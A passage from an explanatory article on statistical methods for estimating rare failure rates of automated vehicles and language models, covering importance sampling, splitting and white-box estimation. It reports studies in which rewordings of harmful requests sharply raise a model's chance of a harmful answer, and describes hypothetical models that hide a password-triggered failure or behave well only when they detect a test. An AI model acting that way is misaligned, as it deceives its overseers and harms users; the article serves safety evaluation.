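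The mixture also can't guarantee reliability deep into the tail by itself. If the proposal never produces some kind of failure, only draws from the base distribution can find it. With 1,000 tests and λ at 10 percent, 100 tests come from the base distribution, so a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate that allows for any possible failure can't be lower than about 3 in 100. To claim a lower rate, the tester needs a reason to believe that the proposal covers the important failures.

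### Accelerated testing of vehicles

Engineers used these methods on automated vehicles before anyone applied them to chatbots. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied rare-event methods to simulations of complete driving systems. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) started from a simulation of ordinary traffic and trained the surrounding vehicles to make occasional hostile manoeuvres. It reports that this greatly reduces the miles needed and keeps the estimate unbiased.

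The changes are sparse, which helps because the weight of a simulated drive is a product of ratios, one for each moment when the proposal departs from ordinary traffic. With many departures, a few drives get huge weights and very many get tiny ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the proposal is well designed.

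Later work has tried to turn such estimates into certificates. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a 2026 method by Dietrich and colleagues. The tester first fits a fast statistical model of where the system starts to fail, running new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. She then samples heavily from the region that looks dangerous, using a defensive mixture, and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9 percent.

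The method gave tighter bounds than direct sampling for a car's adaptive cruise control and for a drone that had to stay within a set height range. The car's failures lay in a small region near the edge of the conditions that a simpler model had marked as safe. The drone's state had more dimensions, so trusting an imperfect model of where the drone fails was riskier. DNV says that the guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and an appropriate operating distribution.

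### Learning a proposal from failures

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal from the failures that a tester has already seen. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use it to test language models on school maths problems. They turned nine problems into templates with variable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. The base distribution gives every version of a template the same probability. Their procedure has five steps:

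1. Start with the base distribution as the proposal, draw a batch of versions and run the model on them.
2. Keep the failures and give each its weight, b(x)/g(x).
3. For each variable in the template, calculate the weighted share of failures at each value.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in the base distribution and estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

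These steps reduce the mismatch between the proposal and the ideal one, which produces only failures, and the method is named after the measure of that mismatch. A round without failures leaves the proposal unchanged, so the method can't start unless the first batches contain some. With a graded score, the tester can begin with a lower threshold and raise it gradually.

The method works well when failures are concentrated, and Kim and colleagues found that they often were. The fraction 2/7 was involved in about 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a problem about juggling balls. The model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the number 35 accounted for 81 percent of failures on a problem about fruit fields. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often went wrong when a recipe called for one cup of water, because it needlessly converted the cup into teaspoons. That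 value accounted for 86 percent of its failures on the problem. A person would not expect any of these numbers to be especially hard.

Producing more failures doesn't always give a better estimate. The juggling problem has 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 appears in about 3 percent of versions. The next table shows what happens if the proposal changes only the share of tests that use 2/7, assuming the remaining 18 percent of failures are spread evenly over the other fractions.

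| Share of tests using 2/7 | Failures found per test, relative to direct sampling | Weight of a failure on any other fraction | Tests needed, relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (direct sampling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28% | 7 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 55% | 14 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| 82% | 21 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 25 | 97 | 17 |

The best share of tests to use on 2/7 is about 28 percent, which cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of three. At 82 percent, which is the share of failures that involve 2/7, the saving disappears because failures on other fractions become rare in the test and are weighted very heavily when they occur. Ten rounds of Kim and colleagues' procedure would bring the share to about 55 percent. They actually cut the number of tests for this model and template by a factor of between 2.4 and 5.4, probably because their proposal distribution also adapted to the other variables.

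Their largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the saving for the same model and problem was only 1.06-fold. Voting leaves mostly the mistakes that a model makes consistently, which are easier to target. Across the 17 pairs of model and template that still had failures with the largest votes, the median saving was 4.6-fold.

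On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254 percent of versions (a depth of 3.6) and Qwen on 0.0614 percent (a depth of 3.2), although both would score above 99.9 percent on an ordinary test. These failure rates are for a majority vote of 16 answers, so they understate how often a user who asks once would get a wrong answer. With a majority vote of four, Qwen failed on 0.15 percent of versions.

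Despite the paper's title, its measured failure rates are nearer three or four nines than five. With the largest votes, they ran from 7.2 percent down to 0.017 percent, or depth 1.1 to 3.8. Nine of the 27 pairs, the ones where a model might have reached five nines, had too few failures to estimate a rate. Kim and colleagues give only an upper bound of 0.00053 percent for them. They calculated that bound as if a million draws from stored answers were a million new tests, but the draws come from only about 100,000 versions of each problem, so depth 5 corresponds to a single version that always fails.

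To check the method, Kim and colleagues first ran the models on every version, which a tester with a larger set of scenarios couldn't do. Templates also make the weights easy to calculate, because every version has a known probability. A log of real prompts doesn't provide these probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists this as one drawback of importance sampling over a model's inputs. Another is that the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero.

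### Rare answers to a single prompt

A tester can also fix the prompt and apply importance sampling to the model's answers, which suits cases where an ordinary request occasionally gets a bad response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to show how much a single answer can miss. The requests used none of the tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

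| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model gives its most likely response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more requests than Llama-3.1-8B at first, but to fewer once there were more than about 1,000 samples of each.

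With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the grader matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never failed. The result for Olmo suggests that false alarms aren't the main reason requests were flagged. If the false-alarm rate was the same for every model, it was at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have caused more of Olmo's requests to be flagged than actually were. False alarms alone would then explain flags on at most 17.9 percent of any model's requests.

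To estimate the harmful share with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to the failure. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A language model writes one token at a time, so this weight is the product of the ratios at each token. If the two models differ by a factor of 1.2 at each of 50 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 9,000. The copy therefore has to stay close to the original. Angell and colleagues chose among candidate copies with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

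Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also tried the method on two other faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

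This comparison can't test the method at much greater depths. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 will produce about one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so direct sampling gives a very noisy reference at that rate. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. That estimate may be right, or the altered copy may have missed the kind of harmful answer Phi-4 is most likely to give.

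The method makes it practical to compare many wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning the same and without trying to deceive. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

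Finally, they used these estimates and extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among new queries. They took the share of tested queries below a given risk and calculated the chance that at least one of n new queries would exceed it, using the same arithmetic as for the 100-year flood. They tested the forecasts by putting 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set and the rest in a simulated deployment, and the forecasts were close to the actual results.

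This was an easy test because the split was random. Seven or eight rewordings of a typical request landed in the evaluation set, and the chance that a given request had no rewordings there was about one in 7,500. The forecast was therefore for new wordings of familiar requests, and its success doesn't show that the method can predict the risk from requests on new subjects. The requests were also all harmful, so the set is far from the base distribution of ordinary use.

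The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products. Angell and colleagues tested fairly small models that answer without extended reasoning, in single-turn conversations. They explain how to extend the calculation to reasoning and longer conversations, but each extension adds more factors to the weights.

### How often proposals miss failures

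Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, published in September, give the missed-failure problem a name, under-coverage. It occurs when a proposal gives some failures too little probability compared with how likely they are in the original model. They split the error of an importance sampling estimate into two parts:

(standard error / failure rate)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

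Here r is the share of the proposal's draws that fail. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. D is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor.

In the invoice example with only two-currency failures, r is 0.25 and D is 0, which gives the standard error of 5.5 percent. Adding the handwritten invoices hardly changes r but raises D to about 20,700. The true standard error is then nine times the failure rate. The tester can't see this, because in 99 percent of runs she has no handwritten invoice to calculate D from.

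A method that learns its proposal can make under-coverage worse. As it gets better at producing the failures it has found, it may produce fewer of the others, making them harder to discover. Yang and colleagues' method penalizes moving too far from the original model, and the penalty becomes stronger when the observed weights grow uneven.

They tested it on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were simple, such as a particular word appearing in the text. For those, they could calculate accurate reference probabilities down to about one in a billion by adding up the probabilities the model gave the word, even if the word never appeared in a sample.

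For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts, their method needed about 1,100 samples for 95 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten. Direct sampling would need about 92 million. Including the training of the proposal, the method was more than 800 times as efficient on average.

This standard is loose, but it is enough to distinguish depth 5 from depth 7. With only 128 samples after training, the typical 95th-percentile error for the rarer words was about 1.2 units of depth.

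The savings in computation were much smaller for compound events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11. For one such event, with a probability of 8 in 100,000, the method took nearly twice as much computation as direct sampling because of the training. Many serious failures are also compound. To destroy data, for example, an agent has to obtain permission and then issue the wrong command. There is also no independent way to calculate how likely such a failure is, so Yang and colleagues couldn't check their method on one.

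Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz tested more realistic failures in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026). They studied versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, that were given extra training to write secure code. In one task, the model failed if its code compared two secret tokens in a way that could leak information about them through its running time. Programs graded the results, and the researchers ran up to hundreds of thousands of direct tests to get reference failure rates.

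Their main estimate uses extrapolation instead of reweighting. They measure the failure rate in an altered version of the model where failures are common, and how quickly that rate changes as the alteration weakens. They then extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to the unaltered model. The estimate depends on the line staying roughly straight, but not on the altered model producing every kind of failure.

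Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference rate, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The comparison includes only cases with at least five failures in the direct tests, so it doesn't show how well the method works at greater depths. On short pieces of code, where failures took a single form, reweighting with a carefully chosen proposal was slightly more accurate than extrapolation, typically missing by a factor of 1.19 rather than 1.36.

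The results differed for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage as the share of reference failures whose exact code also appeared among the altered model's failures. The table shows five of their twelve function cases. An estimate of 1 matches the reference rate.

| Task and stage of training | Reference rate, per 100,000 | Coverage | Reweighted, same samples as extrapolation | Reweighted, separately chosen proposal | Extrapolated |
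|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, late | 12 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.31 |
| Task 502, step 8 | 10 | 0% | 11 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Task 502, step 9 | 8 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| Task 329, early | 390 | 90% | 1.32 | 1.55 | 5.03 |
| Task 326, late | 9 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.86 |

In the top row, both reweighted estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, an error of about 1.8 units of depth. The 95 percent interval for the lower one ran from 0.0082 to 0.020, so even its upper end was 50 times too low. This is the same problem as in the handwritten invoice example, but in a real model. In the next row, the sample did include one of the rare failures, and its large weight raised the estimate to 11 times the reference rate.

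In two of these cases, Task 502 at steps 8 and 9, the code in every reference failure loaded a file safely but didn't handle one kind of error. It failed the benchmark's security test without showing an actual security flaw. The proposal missed a form of failure that counted towards the official rate, though an operator who cared only about unsafe loading might not have minded.

In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues altered the model more and more strongly and reweighted the results. Up to a point, all 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. At the next setting, the median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. A single piece of code had supplied 99.1 percent of that estimate at the previous setting, and it didn't appear in the next batch of 1,024.

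### Checking an estimate

The usual check on an importance sampling estimate is its effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise estimate. For weights w, it is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the full number of observations when the weights are equal and falls close to 1 when one weight dominates. A tester should calculate it separately for the failures, since they determine the estimate, and report how much of the estimate comes from the heaviest failure.

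Both checks would mislead her in the invoice example.

| | Run with no handwritten invoice (99% of runs) | Run with one handwritten invoice (about 1% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Estimate divided by true rate | 0.09 | 91 |
| Effective number of failures | 250 out of 250 | 1 out of 251 |
| Share of estimate from the heaviest failure | 0.4% | 99.9% |
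| Reported standard error | 5.5% | 100% |

The checks give a warning when the estimate is too high but show no problem when it is dangerously low. A tester who saw the warning might discard the handwritten invoice as an outlier or rerun the test until the numbers looked stable, which would remove the only evidence of the larger problem. She should investigate any failure with a large weight first, because it may belong to a kind that the proposal undersamples. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust their training but warn that a good value can't certify coverage, since unobserved failures don't affect it.

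A common measure for comparing methods, the squared relative error (p̂/p − 1)², can also favour estimates that are too low. An estimate of zero scores 1, while one that is ten times too high scores 81. Yang and colleagues found that the event with the worst estimates in a set, which had a probability of around one in 10 billion, showed the largest improvement on this measure. They prefer to measure error in orders of magnitude, which amounts to measuring it in units of depth.

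A better check on coverage is to repeat the estimate with a proposal built in a substantially different way, for example from another set of known failures or by another team. In the top row of Reichherzer and colleagues' results, the two reweighted estimates agreed closely and were both far too low, because they drew on the same family of altered models. The extrapolated estimate was about 100 times higher, which would have alerted a tester to the problem. But disagreement doesn't show which estimate is right. For the early stage of the same task, the extrapolated estimate was five times too high and the reweighted one was nearly correct. Until the tester can explain the difference, it is safer to report the higher failure rate.

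She can also run the whole procedure on an event whose probability she already knows, as Yang and colleagues did with single words. This would catch errors in the weights and show how much the estimates vary. It is less useful for checking whether the samples cover the real failures, which may take more forms than the practice event.

Some direct sampling is still worth keeping, because direct tests that find no failures limit how much the proposal could have missed. In the invoice example, 30,000 draws from the base distribution would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, that chance would be only about 25 percent. Suppose importance sampling puts a system at depth 6 and 300,000 direct tests find no failures. The direct tests support depth 5 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the proposal missed, but the claim of depth 6 depends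 on the proposal's coverage.

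## Reaching rare failures in stages or from a model's internals

Importance sampling depends on a proposal distribution that produces plenty of failures. A tester without one can start with ordinary scenarios and work towards the failures in stages. Statisticians call this splitting, and engineers who study structural collapse use a version known as subset simulation.

### Working up through levels

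Splitting needs a graded risk score that rises as the system gets closer to failing. For a self-driving car, the score might reflect how narrowly the car misses other vehicles. With 200 samples per stage, the tester takes five steps:

1. Draw 200 scenarios from the base distribution, run the system on each and sort them by risk score.
2. Set the first level at the score that the worst 20 reach.
3. Discard the other 180 and copy the 20 survivors until there are 200 again.
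4. Change each copy at random several times, undoing any change that takes it below the level.
5. Set the next level so that a tenth of the new samples reach it, and repeat until a good share of the samples fail.

The random changes also have to respect the base distribution, so that a scenario twice as probable comes up twice as often. A standard accept-or-reject rule, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, ensures this. The failure rate is then a product:

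p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Here p_k is the share of scenarios past level k − 1 that also get past level k, and the last level is failure. If one in ten samples passes each of the first four levels, and 20 of the 200 samples in the last stage fail, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 20/200, or 1 in 100,000.

If the samples in each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 47 percent of the failure rate, or 0.2 units of depth. Direct sampling would need about 440,000 tests for the same precision. Splitting needs 1,000 samples, which take about 8,200 runs of the system if the tester changes each copy ten times and runs the system after every change. Going one unit deeper adds one stage to splitting, whereas direct sampling would need ten times as many tests.

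### Where splitting goes wrong

The risk score may not rise before a failure. Suppose a tester estimates how often an agent deletes a database, using the number of error messages in a run as her score. One deletion in ten follows a long series of errors. The other nine happen when the agent misreads a routine request, with no errors beforehand. Each stage discards the runs without errors, so her final estimate counts only a tenth of the deletions and is one unit of depth too optimistic. More samples won't correct this.

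The copies may also stay close to their starting points. If the ten copies of each survivor remain so alike that they amount to one sample, the standard error in the example rises from 47 to about 136 percent, but a tester who assumes independence will still report 47 percent. She can also miss a whole kind of failure if her first 200 samples include none of the scenarios it develops from, because small random changes are unlikely to create such a scenario later. Repeating the whole procedure from fresh samples helps to reveal this, as does checking how many of the original 200 samples have descendants among the final failures.

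Some failures have no near misses. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request unless the prompt contains an eight-character password. A prompt with seven correct characters gets the same refusal as a prompt with none, so every scenario that doesn't cause the failure has the same score. The tester therefore can't set a first level, and splitting is no better than direct sampling.

### Moving effort between partial responses

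A language model writes its response one token at a time, which provides natural stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses these stages to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. The method needs no second model because every token comes from the model under test.

Suppose the tester starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look harmless and two look worrying. She copies the two worrying responses until there are 50 of them, and keeps a random 50 of the other 98. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless-looking response now has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each worrying one has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The model continues all 100, and the tester regroups them every few tokens. If she regrouped only this once, and ten of the worrying responses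 ended in failure and none of the others did, the estimate would be 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4 percent.

Every group keeps at least one response, so a bad grouping doesn't bias the estimate, unlike the error-message score in the database example. A bad grouping only makes the estimate less precise.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. A classifier scored each story's toxicity. For the prompt in the table, about one story in 80,000 crossed the threshold. Each run used 14,336 samples. The efficiency column shows how many direct samples it would take to match one sample from the method.

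| How they grouped partial stories | Final stories that were toxic | Runs that gave an estimate of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal state at first, then by toxicity score | 76.7% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 97.3% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.1% | 91.2% | 0.18 |

Grouping by toxicity score alone produced the most toxic stories but gave less precise estimates than direct sampling would have. Liu and colleagues explain that the score predicts poorly early on because a story's first few words don't show whether it will turn toxic. The model's internal state contains more information about what will follow.

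Even the best setting is about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was 1.6 times the true probability. The experiment also can't be used to rank the methods by average error, because the reference probability was estimated from about 13 toxic stories in a million direct samples and has a standard error of 28 percent. Liu and colleagues ran two methods that learn a proposal, including the one by Angell and colleagues, but don't report their efficiency. The reported spreads imply that these methods were about 0.5 and 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling, so both were less precise at this budget.

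They then tried harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. In three categories, harmful answers made up 3.8, 2.6 and 0.25 percent of responses, and the average estimates were off by 14 to 26 percent. These failures are too common to show much about how well the method works on rare ones. For the two higher rates, direct sampling with the same budget would have been about as precise.

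The method has a clearer advantage when a tester changes the definition of failure after the run. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, and reused the old samples. All three settings that began with the model's internal state gave estimates within about 2 percent of the new rate. The two learned proposals gave estimates about 60 percent too low, because they concentrated on the more toxic stories that had counted as failures under the original threshold. A tester could therefore use one run to publish the depth at several severity thresholds.

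### Biasing whole responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow their approach from statistical physics. They choose a measure φ of the complete response and sample from a "tilted" version of the model's output distribution:

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) × p(x) / Z(λ)

Here p(x) is the response's normal probability, λ sets the strength and direction of the bias, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To draw from this distribution, they take an existing response, cut it at a random point and have the model write a new ending. An accept-or-reject rule then keeps either the old version or the new one. They repeat this while increasing the bias in steps, so the responses gradually become more extreme. Finally, they estimate all the Z values together and use them to reweight the samples so that they represent the model's normal behaviour.

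Their test used an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model, a single prompt and completions of 100 tokens. They measured each completion's probability and its readability, using an index based on word and sentence length. With about 400 million generated tokens for each measure, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach with the same number of tokens (4.2 million samples).

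Dorman and colleagues analyzed error more thoroughly than most work on language models does. They discarded the first tenth of each chain of edits, dropped levels of bias at which parallel chains disagreed, and calculated 96 percent confidence intervals by resampling whole chains. They also compared the results with those from chains half as long. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their own size, so they trust those only to the right order of magnitude. None of these checks would detect a kind of response that every chain missed.

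The measure also picked out unintended text, as many of the most extreme completions weren't difficult prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the index treats as a very long word.

This approach doesn't require the model's weights, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model if they can supply the beginning of a response and have the model continue it. But the bias needs a measure that varies by degree, and some failures are only present or absent. For these, Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute measure that correlates with the failure, which brings back the risk of choosing one that leads to something other than the failure.

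### Failures that search can't find

If no sample fails, all of these methods give an estimate of zero. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that they therefore miss some of the most important failures. Developers usually look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model on them. This removes the failures they can find, but some failures may be too rare for any practical search to find. The hardest case is a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and would cause harm otherwise. It would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, but perhaps so rarely that testers never see it happen.

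The centre, which researches AI alignment, proposes to estimate how likely a search is to succeed, even when every attempt fails. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately should have a far higher probability of catastrophe than a model that could cause it only by accident.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a cryptographic example that shows such an estimate is possible in principle. The function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives that output a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or depth 77.

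For a neural network, the centre suggests describing the range of internal states at each layer and calculating how the next layer transforms it. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or depth 40. But if a single cause, such as the model detecting that nobody is watching, activates all 20, the probability could be 1 percent, or depth 2. The estimated depth therefore depends almost entirely on whether the analysis finds that common cause.

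The proposal also requires a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and the centre says it doesn't yet know how to build a suitable one.

### Four methods on one benchmark

Wu and Hilton made the first systematic comparison of these methods. They estimated how often language models with one, two and four layers would rank a given token as the most likely next token. The prompts were random strings from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The targets had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured with 4.3 billion direct samples. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

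| Method | How it works | Must find a prompt that gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | Makes tokens that favour the target more common, one position at a time | Yes |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Moves through prompts by replacing single tokens, favouring prompts closer to the target | Yes |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits the model's final internal state into two parts and combines parts from different prompts | No |
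| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the leading token's score | No |

The two importance sampling methods performed best. The one that treats each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that moves through whole prompts worked better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those. Quadratic logit decomposition came third. It splits each internal state into two parts and recombines them, so n states give n² combinations. This lets it reach much rarer events than direct sampling, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

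The benchmark favours search because direct sampling could measure the probability of every target. It therefore can't be used to compare the methods on failures that nobody can find, which were the reason for developing alternatives to search.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Squared error, the usual measure for scoring these estimates, works badly. The table shows how four measures score estimates of an event whose true probability is 1 in a million. Lower scores are better.

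| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error in units of depth | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-power loss, even setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 × 10⁻¹² | Infinite | Infinite | About 1,100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Plain squared error, like squared relative error, penalises an estimate of zero no more than an estimate of twice the true probability. It also penalises an estimate of zero the same as a 10 percent error on an event ten times as common. A method that always returned zero could therefore score very well on average.

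Measuring the error in units of depth, as Yang and colleagues prefer, fixes this but encourages estimates that are too low. Suppose a tester thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. Her best answer under this measure is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 1 in a million, which implies 1,000 failures in a billion uses. But she should expect about 50,000, the average of the two cases. The measure is therefore not a "proper" score, the statistical term for one where reporting the average probability is the best strategy.

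Wu and Hilton scored each method's estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. It is proper and penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. But it is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice wouldn't know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, introduces the shifted-power loss to avoid this. A setting, α, controls how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an equally large overestimate. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both equally, and at α = 2 it is almost the same as Itakura–Saito. A small constant added to the probabilities keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. The size of that penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since a constant 100 times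 smaller would make it about ten times larger in the table, but the paper reports that the ranking of methods stayed the same across a wide range of constants.

### Splitting inside the model

The same paper applies splitting to a model's internal states instead of its prompts. It records the final internal state for many ordinary prompts and fits a heavy-tailed distribution to these states. The risk score is the target token's margin over the most likely other token, which is negative until the target becomes the most likely token. Splitting then moves a population of internal states up through levels of this score, using random changes that favour states typical of the fitted distribution. Because internal states vary continuously, some can be near misses even when no prompts are.

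The paper tested this on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets, and the ranking of the other methods depended on the score. When scored in units of depth, guided splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models. With α at 1.5, guided splitting won on two models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition won, because it tends to overestimate and the score penalizes underestimates heavily. A tester auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but she should choose the penalty before seeing the results.

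The estimates are still rough. Across target tokens, the methods' errors had a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The reference values are uncertain too, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Guided splitting can also reach internal states that no real prompt would produce. The accuracy of its probabilities depends on the fitted distribution, and a poor fit in the tail sometimes led to large underestimates. The paper describes the results as diagnostic evidence and doesn't claim that they can certify a model.

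### How far this is from frontier models

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has focused on simpler systems and a more exact goal. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that analysing how a computation works can always estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling. For a trained model, the analysis may use an explanation of the structure that training created.

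Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Their method calculates the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer's values from the same statistics for the previous layer, without running any input through the network. In a test with four hidden layers of 256 units, it used about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples. Its error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

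But the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers, and the guarantees cover only random weights. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 4 that a conjecture stronger than the matching principle, that analysis can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The matching principle remains open.

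Trained networks are much harder. Frontier models can have trillions of parameters, but the Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on a 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

There may also be a limit in principle to what a model's internals can reveal. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would show. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. The centre proposes to record structure as training creates it. It would still need data on what people ask, because analysing a model cannot show, for example, how many users want homework help.

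None of these methods has produced a tail estimate for a frontier model's complete responses to realistic prompts. Paul Christiano, the centre's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6 well enough to predict how often it solves randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure this by running it. He gives the centre about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

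## Extrapolating past the deepest observed scenario

A tester with graded scores for a thousand scenarios can see how quickly the score rises towards the worst of them. By assuming that the pattern continues, she can estimate the score at depths no test has reached, without observing a failure, choosing a proposal distribution or analysing the model's internals. But beyond her deepest scenario, the estimate depends entirely on the pattern she assumes, and extreme value theory narrows the choice of patterns without settling it.

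### Three kinds of tail

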